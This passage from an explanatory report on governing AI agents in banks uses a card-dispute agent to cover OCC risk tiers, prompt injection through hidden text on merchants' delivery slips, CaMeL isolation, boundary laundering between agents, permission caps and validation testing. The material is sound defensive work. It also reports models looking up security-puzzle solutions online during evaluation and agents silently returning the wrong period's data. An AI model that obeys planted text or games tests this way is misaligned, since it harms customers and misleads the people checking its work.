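| Stores it can write to | Customer's account (provisional credits only); dispute file; case notes. It cannot alter the logs |
| Paths from output to input | Text from each step into the next (seconds); case notes into later disputes with the same merchant (weeks); replies into customer ratings and then tuning (months); rejected claims into the fraud model's training data and then its scores (months) |
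| Linked records | Language model; text-extraction program; card-fraud model |

Some untrusted text is easy to overlook because it sits in the bank's own records. Transaction records contain trading names that merchants chose, and the agent's case notes may repeat a merchant's claims in the agent's words. The bank can find such text by tracing the content of each record to whoever supplied it. It could also record what each of these people stands to gain and how often they can try to influence the agent. The merchant in the boots dispute stands to gain $180 and can try again in every later dispute, while a courier's driver usually has no stake in the result.

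The entry mentions customers' own AI agents because those agents may write some of the messages. The OCC's framework, as Crowell & Moring describe it, distinguishes agents supplied by a bank's providers from external agents outside the bank's control. The bank can't write an inventory entry for a customer's agent because it will never see the agent's instructions, but it can record the channel through which the agent reaches the bank's systems.

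The bank needs to list both the stores an agent can write to and the data that can affect the agent, because the first list alone would miss some feedback loops. For example, customers fill in the ratings database and the dispute agent has no access to it, but the agent's replies influence the ratings, and the ratings change the agent. The agent does write to the dispute file, but this would create no feedback loop if no person or system used the file again.

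Keeping this much detail up to date by hand would take a lot of work. Software could fill in the tools, limits and writable stores from the platform's settings. This would also be more reliable than asking the owner to remember them. A person would still have to trace the paths that run through customers or other models.

### Ranking by materiality

After listing its agents, a bank has to decide which ones deserve the most work. SR 26-2 excludes agents, but a bank can still borrow its ranking method. The method starts with materiality, which combines a model's exposure and its purpose. The agencies generally treat a model as riskier if its purpose is to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. The method also considers inherent risk, which comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and any shortage of data. The bank then judges overall model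 risk by considering inherent risk in light of materiality, so a complicated model that nobody relies on can still rank low. For an immaterial model, the bank may need only to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

The dispute agent handles 10,000 disputes a month, covering $1.8 million in charges. Its purpose is sensitive because the bank has legal duties to customers who dispute a charge. Its inherent risk is also high because the model is complex and its inputs include any text a merchant chooses to write.

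This method doesn't directly measure an agent's authority to act. The agent handles the same $1.8 million in charges whether it decides the disputes or drafts letters for a clerk. A bank could argue that an agent that only drafts has less exposure because the clerk makes the decision, and SR 26-2 does list a model's use as one influence on its risk. But the agencies wrote the method for models that produce estimates, such as scorecards, which have no authority to act and so didn't need a separate measure of it.

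### The OCC's seven factors and four tiers

The OCC's framework, a resource for examiners rather than a rule for banks, treats the authority to act as a main factor in risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks may classify their AI uses by potential consequences, "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

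Steptoe list seven factors in the ranking method.

- Decision consequence is what follows if the output or action is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether the bank can undo it.
- Customer or financial impact is the size of the harm.
- Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person. Greenberg Traurig pair it with the scope of the system's permissions.
- Data sensitivity depends on the information the system can reach.
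- Explainability, according to Legal 500, means being able to trace an output to reasons good enough for legal duties, such as the notice a lender sends to an applicant it refuses.
- Provenance is where the system comes from, including whether the bank built it or depends on another company's model.

The OCC illustrates the result with four tiers, which Crowell & Moring reproduce with their examples.

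| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with little or no reversibility and high financial or customer impact; at least partly autonomous | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds; market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly or gives advice that carries great weight; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; customer communications started by an agent; handling money-laundering alerts; coding help that changes internal code or access to data |
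| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions, and a person must approve its output; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summarising internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4: Low | No exposure to customer or financial data, no direct action, full human control | Internal productivity tools; coding help; general questions from employees |

Coding assistants appear in both Tier 2 and Tier 4. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify them by their permissions and possible effect on live systems, whatever it calls them. An assistant that suggests code to a programmer poses a different risk from one that can change who has access to customer data.

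According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier. A bank therefore has to use judgement when a system, such as the dispute agent, fits one tier on some factors and another on the rest.

### The same model in two tiers

In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared banks' use of AI with the history of electronic trading. Firms first used electronic trading to inform human decisions, then as a co-pilot, and finally as an agent that acted for them. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) quotes him as saying that the consequences of weak controls "increase steeply" from one stage to the next.

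Suppose the bank takes the dispute agent through the last two of these stages without changing its language model. In the first, the agent recommends a decision and drafts a reply, and a clerk must approve both. In the second, the agent issues credits, closes disputes and sends replies itself, while staff monitor it.

| Factor | Drafts for staff | Acts itself |
|---|---|---|
| Decision consequence | A bad recommendation, which a clerk may catch | A wrong credit, refusal or letter |
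| Reversibility | The clerk can change the draft | The bank can reverse a credit, but a customer it wrongly refuses may give up |
| Customer or financial impact | Low if the clerk checks properly | Up to $500 per credit, across thousands of disputes |
| Autonomy | A person approves every decision | A person watches and can intervene |
| Data sensitivity | Customers' transactions | Customers' transactions |
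| Explainability | A clerk can give the reasons for a refusal | The reasons have to come from the agent's record |
| Provenance | Vendor's model, tuned by the bank | Vendor's model, tuned by the bank |
| Tier | 3 | 2 |

The drafting version fits Tier 3 imperfectly because the sensitivity of card transactions is more than "limited", so a cautious bank might choose Tier 2. But the OCC's example of summarising documents for credit memos could also involve borrowers' finances, so Tier 3 is defensible if the clerks really review the drafts.

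Whether they do depends on staffing. Ten clerks sharing 10,000 disputes over 20 working days would each handle 50 a day, with nine minutes for each dispute in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Two clerks would have less than two minutes per dispute. At that speed they would probably accept most recommendations, and the agent's advice would influence decisions enough to put it in Tier 2. Cutting staff could therefore move the agent up a tier even if the software stayed the same.

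The second version belongs at least in Tier 2 because it sends letters to customers without approval, which would be enough even if it could not issue credits. It also resembles the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1, but its credits are small and provisional. The strongest argument for Tier 1 is that the $500 limit does not cap refusals, and the bank may never learn that a refusal was wrong. Tier 2 still seems right while staff monitor refusals as well as credits. If the bank made the credits final, raised the limit to $10,000 or stopped monitoring, Tier 2 would be hard to justify.

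An inventory that listed only the model's name and version would not distinguish between the two versions of the agent. Steptoe says more generally that changing an agent's authority or access can materially alter its risk even if the underlying model stays the same. A bank therefore has to rank an agent together with its permissions, and rank it again when those permissions change.

### Untrusted text and feedback paths

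The seven factors don't include exposure to untrusted text, even indirectly. A version of the dispute agent that accepted only menu choices from customers and a yes-or-no signature record from the courier, with the same model, permissions, data and monitoring, would get the same answers on all seven factors and also land in Tier 2. Yet a merchant who hides instructions in pale type on his slip could attack only the original agent, because the other version doesn't read the slip.

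The OCC does address prompt injection elsewhere in the framework, and it links the danger to an agent's permissions, which the ranking factors cover. One can also argue that a tier should measure how much harm a failure would cause, and that security staff should assess the chance of an attack. On that view, an extra factor would add little, particularly since most useful agents read some text from outsiders.

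The problem with this argument is that the OCC suggests more intensive controls as the consequences rise, so if a bank leaves injection out of the ranking, an agent in a low tier may get little testing for it. Tier 4's examples include "internal productivity tools". Microsoft 365 Copilot could be classified as one, yet in the EchoLeak demonstration an outsider's email made it leak private data. A careful reading of the Tier 4 profile would exclude an assistant with access to customer files, but not one with access only to the bank's own unpublished plans, provided those plans held no financial data.

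Banks can cover part of the gap by scoring the existing factors differently. For decision consequence, staff would consider what happens if the agent makes a mistake and what happens if an outsider chooses its next action from everything its permissions allow. The dispute agent's mistakes would affect customers and merchants more or less at random, whereas an attacker would pick the most profitable action and repeat it. This approach captures how bad an attack could be, but it still gives the dispute agent and its menu-driven version nearly the same score because it leaves out how easily an attacker can take control of each one.

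The factors can also understate the risk from feedback paths, because they lead a bank to assess one decision at a time. A $180 credit is small and reversible. But in the earlier tuning example, the strength of the feedback loop made a fivefold difference to the eventual monthly cost of excess credits, even with the same permissions and data. It would help to score customer or financial impact over a year rather than per decision, and to ask whether the bank can reverse changes to the agent's memory and model, since it may recover a credit and still have an agent that is too generous.

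That adjustment covers feedback better than the first one covers untrusted text, but it requires someone to know that the feedback path exists. A manager who scores the dispute agent without tracing its link to the fraud model will unknowingly underestimate the agent's impact.

Adding two more factors to a scoring formula might barely change an agent's score. Suppose a bank scores each of the seven factors from 1 to 4, with 4 the riskiest, and an agent averages 2. If the bank adds an eighth factor for untrusted text and the agent scores 4 on it, the average rises only to 2.25, which would probably leave the agent in the same tier.

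The older method helps a bank judge how likely a system is to fail. Inherent risk in SR 26-2 includes the quality of a model's inputs. The agencies presumably had faulty data in mind, but a delivery slip with planted instructions is also a poor-quality input. The guidance also tells banks to consider interactions and dependencies among models when they assess aggregate risk, and they can reasonably include feedback between systems in that assessment. The OCC's tiers mainly grade consequences and authority, so a bank that replaced the older ranking with the tiers would lose some of its basis for judging the likelihood of failure.

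It therefore makes sense to record both exposures separately from the tier, as marks on the inventory entry that require particular tests however low the agent ranks. The drafting version of the dispute agent would be in Tier 3 with both marks. The bank would have to test it with hostile delivery slips before using it, even though a clerk approves every decision, because the clerk may read only the agent's summary.

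## Designing the agent and limiting what it can do

Banks often keep using models they do not fully trust. A scorecard may be based on little data about students, or a recession may have made its sample a poor guide to new applicants. SR 11-7 described several ways to respond without retiring such a model, such as limiting its use, adjusting its output conservatively, or relying on it only alongside other methods. Lenders also let loan officers decide doubtful cases. Each of these responses has a counterpart for an agent.

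| Response | Card scorecard | Card-dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | The bank does not use it for students | Permissions restrict its tools, its data and the size of a credit |
| Conservative adjustment | The bank adds 20% to every estimated default rate | The agent issues provisional credits and passes unclear cases to staff |
| Human sign-off | A loan officer decides applications near the cut-off | A clerk approves credits above a set amount |

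Conservative adjustment is the hardest to carry over to AI agents. Adding 20% to a default rate always makes a lender more careful, but in a dispute, a credit protects the customer while a refusal protects the bank's money, so neither is the careful choice for both. The nearest equivalent is to prefer actions the bank can undo.

These measures suit a system that sometimes makes mistakes. Some people also try to mislead the dispute agent, so the bank needs defences against the text they write.

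### Filters and safety training

Safety training, labels on outside text and filters on incoming documents make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction. A platform can also repeat the bank's instructions after the merchant's text.

A bank can add most of these defences to an existing agent, but they all depend on a model judging text correctly. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) share David C's doubt that such defences can ever stop every attack. They point to image recognition, where more than a decade of research has not solved the problem of pictures altered to fool a classifier.

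Combining defences can give a false sense of precision. Suppose the language model follows the instructions in 1% of hostile delivery slips and a filter misses 10% of them. Multiplying the two gives an attack success rate of 0.1%, but that figure is correct only if the slips that work on the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter. A merchant can also keep rewriting his text until it gets past both defences, then reuse it.

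### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designs that would limit the damage even if a model followed every planted instruction. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding software should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns, and the table shows how they apply to the dispute agent.

| Pattern | How the dispute agent would work | What the bank gives up |
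|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Any weighing of evidence |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any document | Following up something unexpected in a slip |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and may return only "yes" or "no" | Details that do not fit the permitted answers |
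| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees documents; another reads documents but has no tools | Direct reactions by the tool-using model to what a document contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any document arrives, and the program handles the dispute | Any step the program did not anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The platform deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query | Replies that draw on the customer's own words |

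CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. In the dispute over the $180 boots, it could work as follows.

1. A planning model reads the bank's instructions and the type of dispute. It writes a short program that looks up the transaction, fetches the slip and checks for a courier's signature. The program closes the dispute if there is a signature and issues a credit if there is not.
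2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the slip, it asks a reading model, which has no tools, whether the courier obtained a signature.
3. The software stores the answer without showing it to the planning model, along with a record of where it came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the sources of the values involved against the bank's policies. It could block an email of customer data to an address that came from a slip, for example.

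CaMeL normally treats the user's request as trusted. A bank cannot trust a request from a customer who wants a refund, so in this version the planning model receives only the dispute type that the customer picked from a menu.

The merchant's pale text can no longer add an action. A request in it for the customer's other transactions has no effect because the program has no step that sends them. But if the text causes the reading model to answer that the courier obtained a signature, the program closes the dispute as the merchant wanted. Security researchers call this branch steering because the text determines which of its existing paths the program takes.

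CaMeL would therefore not stop the example attack, but it would reduce it to something more familiar, like forgery. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker who tricks a reading model into labelling a file as an invoice could have achieved the same with a real invoice. Likewise, the merchant could have forged a signature instead of tricking the model. Banks already know how to check for forged documents, and the program could ask the courier directly.

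### What the isolation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, while completing about as many tasks as before. Newer tests showed a larger drop in completed tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave 112 industrial-maintenance tasks to a coordinating agent that delegated work to four specialist agents. Protecting every agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the original one on CaMeL.

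If the dispute agent lost 13.4 points, staff would have to handle another 1,340 of its 10,000 monthly disputes. At nine minutes each, that is about 200 hours of work a month, more than one full-time clerk could do. Nobody has tested CaMeL on card disputes, so the figure only gives a sense of scale.

Most failures happened because the model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a slip in Portuguese can call a translation tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Some failures were also hard to notice, because specialist agents that could not find data for the requested period sometimes returned data for a nearby one, and the program carried on. A bank should not assume that every dispute the agent mishandles will reach a clerk.

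In a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but two older models accounted for most of the improvement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For a bank using GPT-5.5, this test shows a 13-point loss from CaMeL and no measurable benefit. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero result may reflect the attacks in the test, and that attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model. CaMeL's protection does not depend on whether anyone has seen an attack before. That seems worth the loss for an agent that can release wire transfers, but a bank could reasonably decide otherwise for one that issues small provisional credits.

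### Agents that instruct other agents

The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited messages between agents. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which included a planted request to email them to an outside address. Neither agent obeyed it. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted request, into its instructions to a notification agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as trusted, so it wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the outside address.

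Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Every agent used CaMeL, but the text gained authority as it passed from one agent to the next. Their remedy splits each message so that instructions go to the receiving agent's planning model, while anything that came from a tool goes separately, as data the planning model cannot see. Ordinary software enforces the split. No attack in the test succeeded after this change, but it lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

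The protection is limited by how well the software tracks where data came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking can miss some indirect influences, such as a value that the program sets only because an untrusted condition was false.

### Permissions, rate limits and circuit breakers

Permission limits restrict what an attacker can do after an attack succeeds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not determine which actions an agent is authorised to take. The dispute agent's login might give it access to every account at the bank, although each dispute concerns one card. The platform could instead give the agent a key that works only for that card and expires when the dispute closes. Security specialists call this least privilege.

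A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, for example 50 credits an hour. A circuit breaker automatically suspends a function when a measure crosses a threshold, such as the day's credits reaching twice their usual total. Greenberg Traurig lists both among the controls in the OCC's framework, along with tested fallback processes. The fallback matters because an attacker might trip the breaker on purpose, leaving honest customers to wait while staff take over.

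Like the $500 limit, these controls work even if the language model is completely fooled, but they do little to stop an attacker who stays below the thresholds.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for dangerous combinations of permissions. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
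- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs to read untrustworthy input, access customer data and take actions should not run without supervision. The dispute agent does all three, since it reads merchants' slips, looks up customers' transactions and issues credits. The bank could remove the untrustworthy input by replacing the slips with a yes-or-no record from the courier. It could also have the agent draft decisions for a clerk to approve. The agent could not do its job without access to customer data.

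The rule is easy to apply, but Meta says that it does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or the less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in a reply. The rule also counts properties within a session, so it can miss untrusted text that an agent saved to memory earlier. For example, a session with no outside documents might still start with a saved note that repeats a merchant's text.

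### Controls on memory and ratings

The simplest protection for memory is to restrict who can write to it and in what form. The dispute agent could save the merchant's name, the outcome and whether the courier confirmed a signature, but no free text, which could contain an instruction. Only staff could mark a merchant's evidence as reliable. Unless a clerk entered them, the agent would lose useful observations, for example that a merchant's slips often show the wrong year.

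If the bank wants free-text notes, it can label each with its source. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that information should not become more trusted when it passes between agents, and that an agent should not carry earlier conversations that contain untrusted material into a new task. The same reasoning applies to notes an agent writes for itself. A note based on a merchant's slip should keep the label "merchant" however the agent words it, and a summary of several notes should get the label of the least trusted note.

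Software has to act on these labels, because the language model may ignore "source: merchant" if the platform merely prints it above a note. A CaMeL-style platform could instead send such notes only to the reading model. But labels spread, and nearly every dispute involves something a merchant or customer wrote, so most of the memory would soon be off limits to the planning model.

Customers' ratings need a different kind of separation. The bank could store them where the people who tune the model can read them but no automatic process can train on them. It would then tune the model on disputes that staff had checked against evidence from both sides. This would weaken the ratings loop and keep the ratings useful as a measure of satisfaction, because a score that the bank trains an agent to raise is no longer an independent check on that agent. The training set would be much smaller, though,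 since customers rate thousands of disputes a month and staff can check perhaps a few hundred.

### What 5,000 hostile documents could cost

Suppose the bank receives 5,000 hostile documents a year, 0.1% of them succeed, and each success produces a $500 credit that the bank never recovers. Then

expected loss = 5,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $2,500

If each document succeeded or failed independently, the yearly total would stay close to this figure. The bank would lose more than $6,000 in only about one year in 500, and a manager could reasonably decide that further defences were not worth buying.

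Hostile documents are not independent, however, because attackers can copy them. If all 5,000 contain the same text, there might be a 0.1% chance that it works every time and a 99.9% chance that it never works. The expected loss would still be $2,500, but the bank would lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $2.5 million in the other.

Real attackers would also learn. Suppose they try a new text each time until one works, then use it for every remaining document. With *N* documents and a success rate of *p* for each new text,

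expected successes = *N* − (1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*] / *p*

For 5,000 documents and a 0.1% chance that each new text works, this comes to about 4,008 successes, or $2.0 million. The attackers need about 1,000 attempts on average to find a text that works, and nearly every attempt after that succeeds.

| How the documents are related | Expected yearly loss | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $2,500 | More than $6,000, about one year in 500 |
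| One text that always or never works | $2,500 | $2.5 million, one year in 1,000 |
| New texts until one works, then copies | $2.0 million | Up to $2.5 million |

The last row assumes that attackers immediately share what they find and that the bank never notices. If copies worked only half the time, the expected loss would still be about $1 million. The 0.1% success rate is the same in every row, so a bank that knows only this rate cannot tell which row applies to it.

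A cap on total credits limits the loss, but a single cap for the whole bank has to be high enough to cover honest customers' credits. If half of the $1.8 million in monthly disputes deserves a credit, legitimate credits come to $900,000. A cap of $1 million would then let attackers take up to $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year.

Narrower caps, such as a limit for each merchant, work better. Suppose the 5,000 documents come from 50 small merchants, and the agent may credit only $2,000 a year in disputes involving any one of them before staff take over. The bank can then lose at most $100,000 a year. Large retailers would need higher caps, and attackers could open more merchant accounts, but each account takes time to open and has to pass identity checks.

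These caps don't help if the hostile text makes the agent refuse valid claims. At an average of $180 per claim, 5,000 wrong refusals would cost customers $900,000. The bank would need a similar limit on how many claims against one merchant the agent may refuse before a clerk reviews them.

### Borrowing from credit risk

Bankers have a standard way to break down expected losses on loans. They multiply the probability of default by the share of the money they would lose and by the amount outstanding at the time. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to agents:

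expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

| Loans | Agents | In the card-dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of at least one harmful action in a run | Depends on the chance of harm at each step and the number of steps |
| Loss given default | Size of the harm, less what the bank can detect and repair in time | A $500 credit costs $350 on average if the bank detects 60% of wrong credits and recovers half of those |
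| Exposure at default | Reach: the accounts, records or money the agent could affect | One card, or every card if its login allows it |

A borrower in trouble often draws on the unused part of a credit line, so a bank counts some of that unused credit as exposure. An attacker may likewise use permissions that an agent rarely uses, so the bank should measure the agent's reach by what its permissions allow rather than by past use.

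Nagaraj and Lee give the probability of at least one harmful action in a run of *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the chance of harm at each step. By this formula, longer runs are riskier, but doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability when *h* is small. At *h* = 1%, it rises from 9.6% for ten steps to 18.2% for twenty. Nagaraj and Lee mistakenly write that it more than doubles.

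The three factors also tend to get worse together. An attack makes harmful actions more likely, may hide them from the bank's monitoring and can extend the agent's reach. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, multiplying the averages of the three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per run, while the true average loss was $1,775. These numbers, like the rest of the paper's, are illustrative.

Copied attacks are like recessions in credit risk, which make many borrowers default at once. Many agents may fail together because the same text works on the language model they share. In another of the simulations, a single agent needed a buffer of $2,245 against bad outcomes. When the risk was spread over 256 independent agents, the buffer fell to $153 per agent, but it fell only to $782 if the agents shared a model.

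The analogy fails at the point where a bank would set aside capital. Money can make good a lost loan, but it cannot make leaked data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a bank has to prevent irreversible actions, and they give a test for when no other control can be enough. If a run has probability *p* of an irreversible loss of at least *θ*, then

average loss in the worst 1% of runs ≥ *θ* × min(1, *p*/0.01)

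For a $500 credit with *p* = 0.1%, the right-hand side is $50, and for a $50,000 wire transfer it is $5,000. If the bank's limit for this average is $2,500, the wire agent fails no matter how much the bank spends on detecting and reversing losses afterwards. The bank would have to remove the agent's ability to send such transfers.

This conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that review cannot stop an irreversible action, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that it weakens if review sometimes can. A clerk who blocks 90% of bad transfers before they go out would reduce the $5,000 to $500. The case for letting an agent prepare wire transfers therefore depends heavily on how reliably the clerk blocks bad ones.

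### When human approval works

A clerk has an advantage over another filter because text that fools a language model usually does not fool a person. A copied attack is therefore much less likely to get past both the model and the clerk. The clerk loses this advantage if the screen shows only the agent's summary, which may repeat the merchant's lie. The screen should show both the original slip and the extracted text that the model received, because the clerk will overlook pale type on the slip.

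Several sources warn that approval becomes a formality at high volume. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention tired or overloaded reviewers approving unsafe actions, and Meta mentions users blindly confirming warnings. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC's framework says that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. These warnings are plausible, but they include no measurements that a bank could use to work out how many approvals a day are too many.

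The rarity of successful attacks is another concern. If five of the 5,000 hostile documents succeed among 120,000 disputes a year, a clerk who reviews 12,000 of them will meet one successful attack every two years on average. The agent's ordinary mistakes will give the clerk other things to correct, which should help. But if the agent is usually right, a clerk who approves everything will seem to have good judgement for a long time.

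Requiring fewer approvals gives reviewers more time for each one. If software sends clerks only the 5% of disputes with large credits or conflicting evidence, two clerks share 500 cases a month and have 36 minutes for each. The rule for selecting cases must not depend on the agent's own confidence, because hostile text could raise it.

For small routine actions, the bank could approve a budget instead of each payment. Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI* describes this alternative, and likens authorisation to dual control in treasury departments, where one person cannot release a payment alone. A manager might authorise $20,000 of credits for the day, and the software would stop the agent when it had spent them. This only makes sense if the bank can afford to lose the whole budget.

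A bank can measure how often its own clerks catch bad cases by mixing fake ones into their normal work and counting how many they stop. For the wire agent, a clerk who stops 40 of 100 fake transfers would reduce the $5,000 figure only to $3,000, still over the $2,500 limit. A clerk who stops 70 would reduce it to $1,500, and the test would no longer rule out the agent, provided the fakes were as hard to spot as real attacks.

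## Testing an agent before it is used

Fake transfers show how well clerks catch bad cases, but validators have to judge the whole system before it handles its first dispute. They can adapt the two main parts of their usual procedure. To review conceptual soundness, or whether a design suits its purpose, they can trace which text can influence which actions. For outcomes analysis, which usually compares outputs with what happened, they can test complete runs on ordinary work and under attack.

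### Tests for text that a person will read

Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo adapted both parts to generative AI in 2025, following SR 11-7. For conceptual soundness, their validators review the choice of language model, the data, the instructions and settings, fairness, and how explainable the outputs are. They also compare the system with simpler alternatives, which would be a good first test for an agent. A validator could compare the dispute agent with a ten-line program that issues a credit whenever the courier has no signature. If the program decides nearly as many disputes correctly, the bank has little reason to accept the agent's exposure to hostile text.

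Their outcomes analysis covers performance, robustness, weak spots, hallucination and offensive language. To test robustness, validators change an input's wording but not its meaning, for example with synonyms or misspellings, and check that the output stays much the same. To find weak spots, they group inputs by meaning and measure performance on each group. This could reveal that the dispute agent handles cancelled hotel bookings worse than missing parcels. One test for hallucination is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning.

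Bhattacharyya and colleagues had in mind systems that summarise phone calls, answer questions from documents and draft memos. One of their controls keeps outputs out of automated workflows and requires a qualified person to review each one before anyone relies on it. The dispute agent could meet that condition when it drafts for a clerk, but not when it issues credits, because its tool calls are then an automated workflow. The framework has no tests for tool calls, memory that carries over between tasks or feedback loops.

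Some of its tests could even give a successful injection a high score. A system that answers from documents gets a score for "faithfulness", the share of its statements that the retrieved documents support. If the pale type on the delivery slip states that the courier obtained a signature, a letter repeating that statement is fully faithful to the slip. Asking the model again to see whether its answers agree won't reveal the problem if the planted text works every time. Validators have to check the agent against evidence the attacker did not write.

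### Which text can reach which action

When validators review a scorecard, they ask whether each variable has a good reason to affect the score. For an agent, they can ask whether each source of text has a good reason to affect each action. The inventory entry for the dispute agent lists five sources of untrusted text. Four of the agent's actions change something or send something out: issuing a credit, closing a dispute, replying to a customer and saving a note. That makes 20 pairs of source and action. All the text enters the model in one stream, so any source can affect any of these actions unless software prevents it.

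The validator assumes that the model will obey any instruction it reads and works out what the platform would still allow.

| Text | Who can write it | Worst result if the model obeys | Limits in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery slip | Merchant | The agent closes a valid dispute and saves a false note | No access to other cards or disputes |
| Message | Customer | The agent credits up to $500 without a valid claim, again in each new dispute | No credit above $500 |
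| Trading name in a transaction record | Merchant | Same as the delivery slip | Same as the delivery slip, but a filter on incoming documents never checks the name |
| Comment on a delivery | Courier's driver | The agent closes a valid dispute or credits an invalid one | No credit above $500 |
| Saved case note | The agent, often repeating one of the others | Wrong decisions in every later dispute with the merchant | None on what a note may contain |

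Closing every path would make the agent useless. The delivery slip is evidence, so it should affect whether the agent closes this dispute, but not how much the agent trusts the merchant's next slip. For each combination, the validator therefore records what influence the text should have and whether software enforces that limit. The bank can close the path from slip to case note by letting the agent save only fixed fields. The path from slip to decision must stay open, so the bank has to cap the losses from it and concentrate its attack tests there.

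The review also has to trace text that the agent saves and reads again later. A later run that starts from a saved note contains no outside document, so a reviewer who looked only at that run might call it safe.

Validators can test the software limits by replacing the language model with a script that requests everything the agent must never do, such as issuing a $600 credit, opening another customer's transactions or altering the logs. The platform should refuse every request. Permissions are ordinary software and give the same result each time unless somebody changes the code, so validators don't need to repeat each test hundreds of times.

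A path review depends on a complete list of sources. A validator can check the list by putting a different nonsense word into every field that an outsider can fill in, then searching the model's recorded inputs for those words. If the word from the trading name field appears in the model's input for a later dispute, the validator has found a path that may be missing from the list.

### Checking complete runs

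In the other half of validation, testers connect a copy of the platform to simulated accounts and give it disputes to decide. Past disputes that staff settled on firm evidence make good ordinary cases. After each run, a program checks whether the right customer has the right credit, whether the dispute has the right status, and what the agent added to its notes.

Testers also need to examine how the agent reached its answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reviewed transcripts of models solving a set of 40 security puzzles. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution online, and one in which an older model, o3, had done so. Counting these puzzles as solved would have overstated the skill the models had shown. Similarly, if the dispute agent reaches the right decision without opening the courier's record, it may have guessed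 from the merchant's name, and a validator could discover this only by checking the trajectory.

Breeden argues in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) that a language model in financial services should do as well as people in similar roles. This standard works well for ordinary disputes, because the bank can give clerks and the agent the same files and compare their decisions. It is too lenient for attacks, because a text that fools one copy of the agent can fool all of them.

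Some attacks are easy to detect. The dispute agent should never credit a customer who has no dispute, so one such credit in a test shows a failure. But the agent closes disputes in merchants' favour every day, sometimes wrongly even when no one is attacking it. To tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, testers can run each dispute twice, once with a clean slip and once with the planted line added.

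Take 1,000 disputes that the customer ought to win. The agent sides with the merchant in 40 of them when the slip is clean and in 70 when it carries the planted line. In 50 disputes (call this number *b*) only the version with the planted line goes wrong, and in 20 (*c*) only the clean version does, because the agent's decisions vary somewhat from run to run. With *n* pairs, the effect of the attack and its 95% margin of error are

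(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here the effect is 3%, with a range of about 1.4% to 4.6%. A validator who looked only at the 7% error rate under attack would overstate the merchant's influence, and one who looked only at the clean runs would miss it.

### AgentDojo's design and what came after it

Most current tests of this kind resemble the one that *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. It simulates four settings, which are office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. Each setting has ordinary tasks and attackers' goals, and testers pair every task with every goal in the same setting. In banking, the agent has 11 tools. One of its 16 tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one of the nine attackers' goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. That gives 16 × 9 = 144 attack cases in banking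 and 629 across all four settings.

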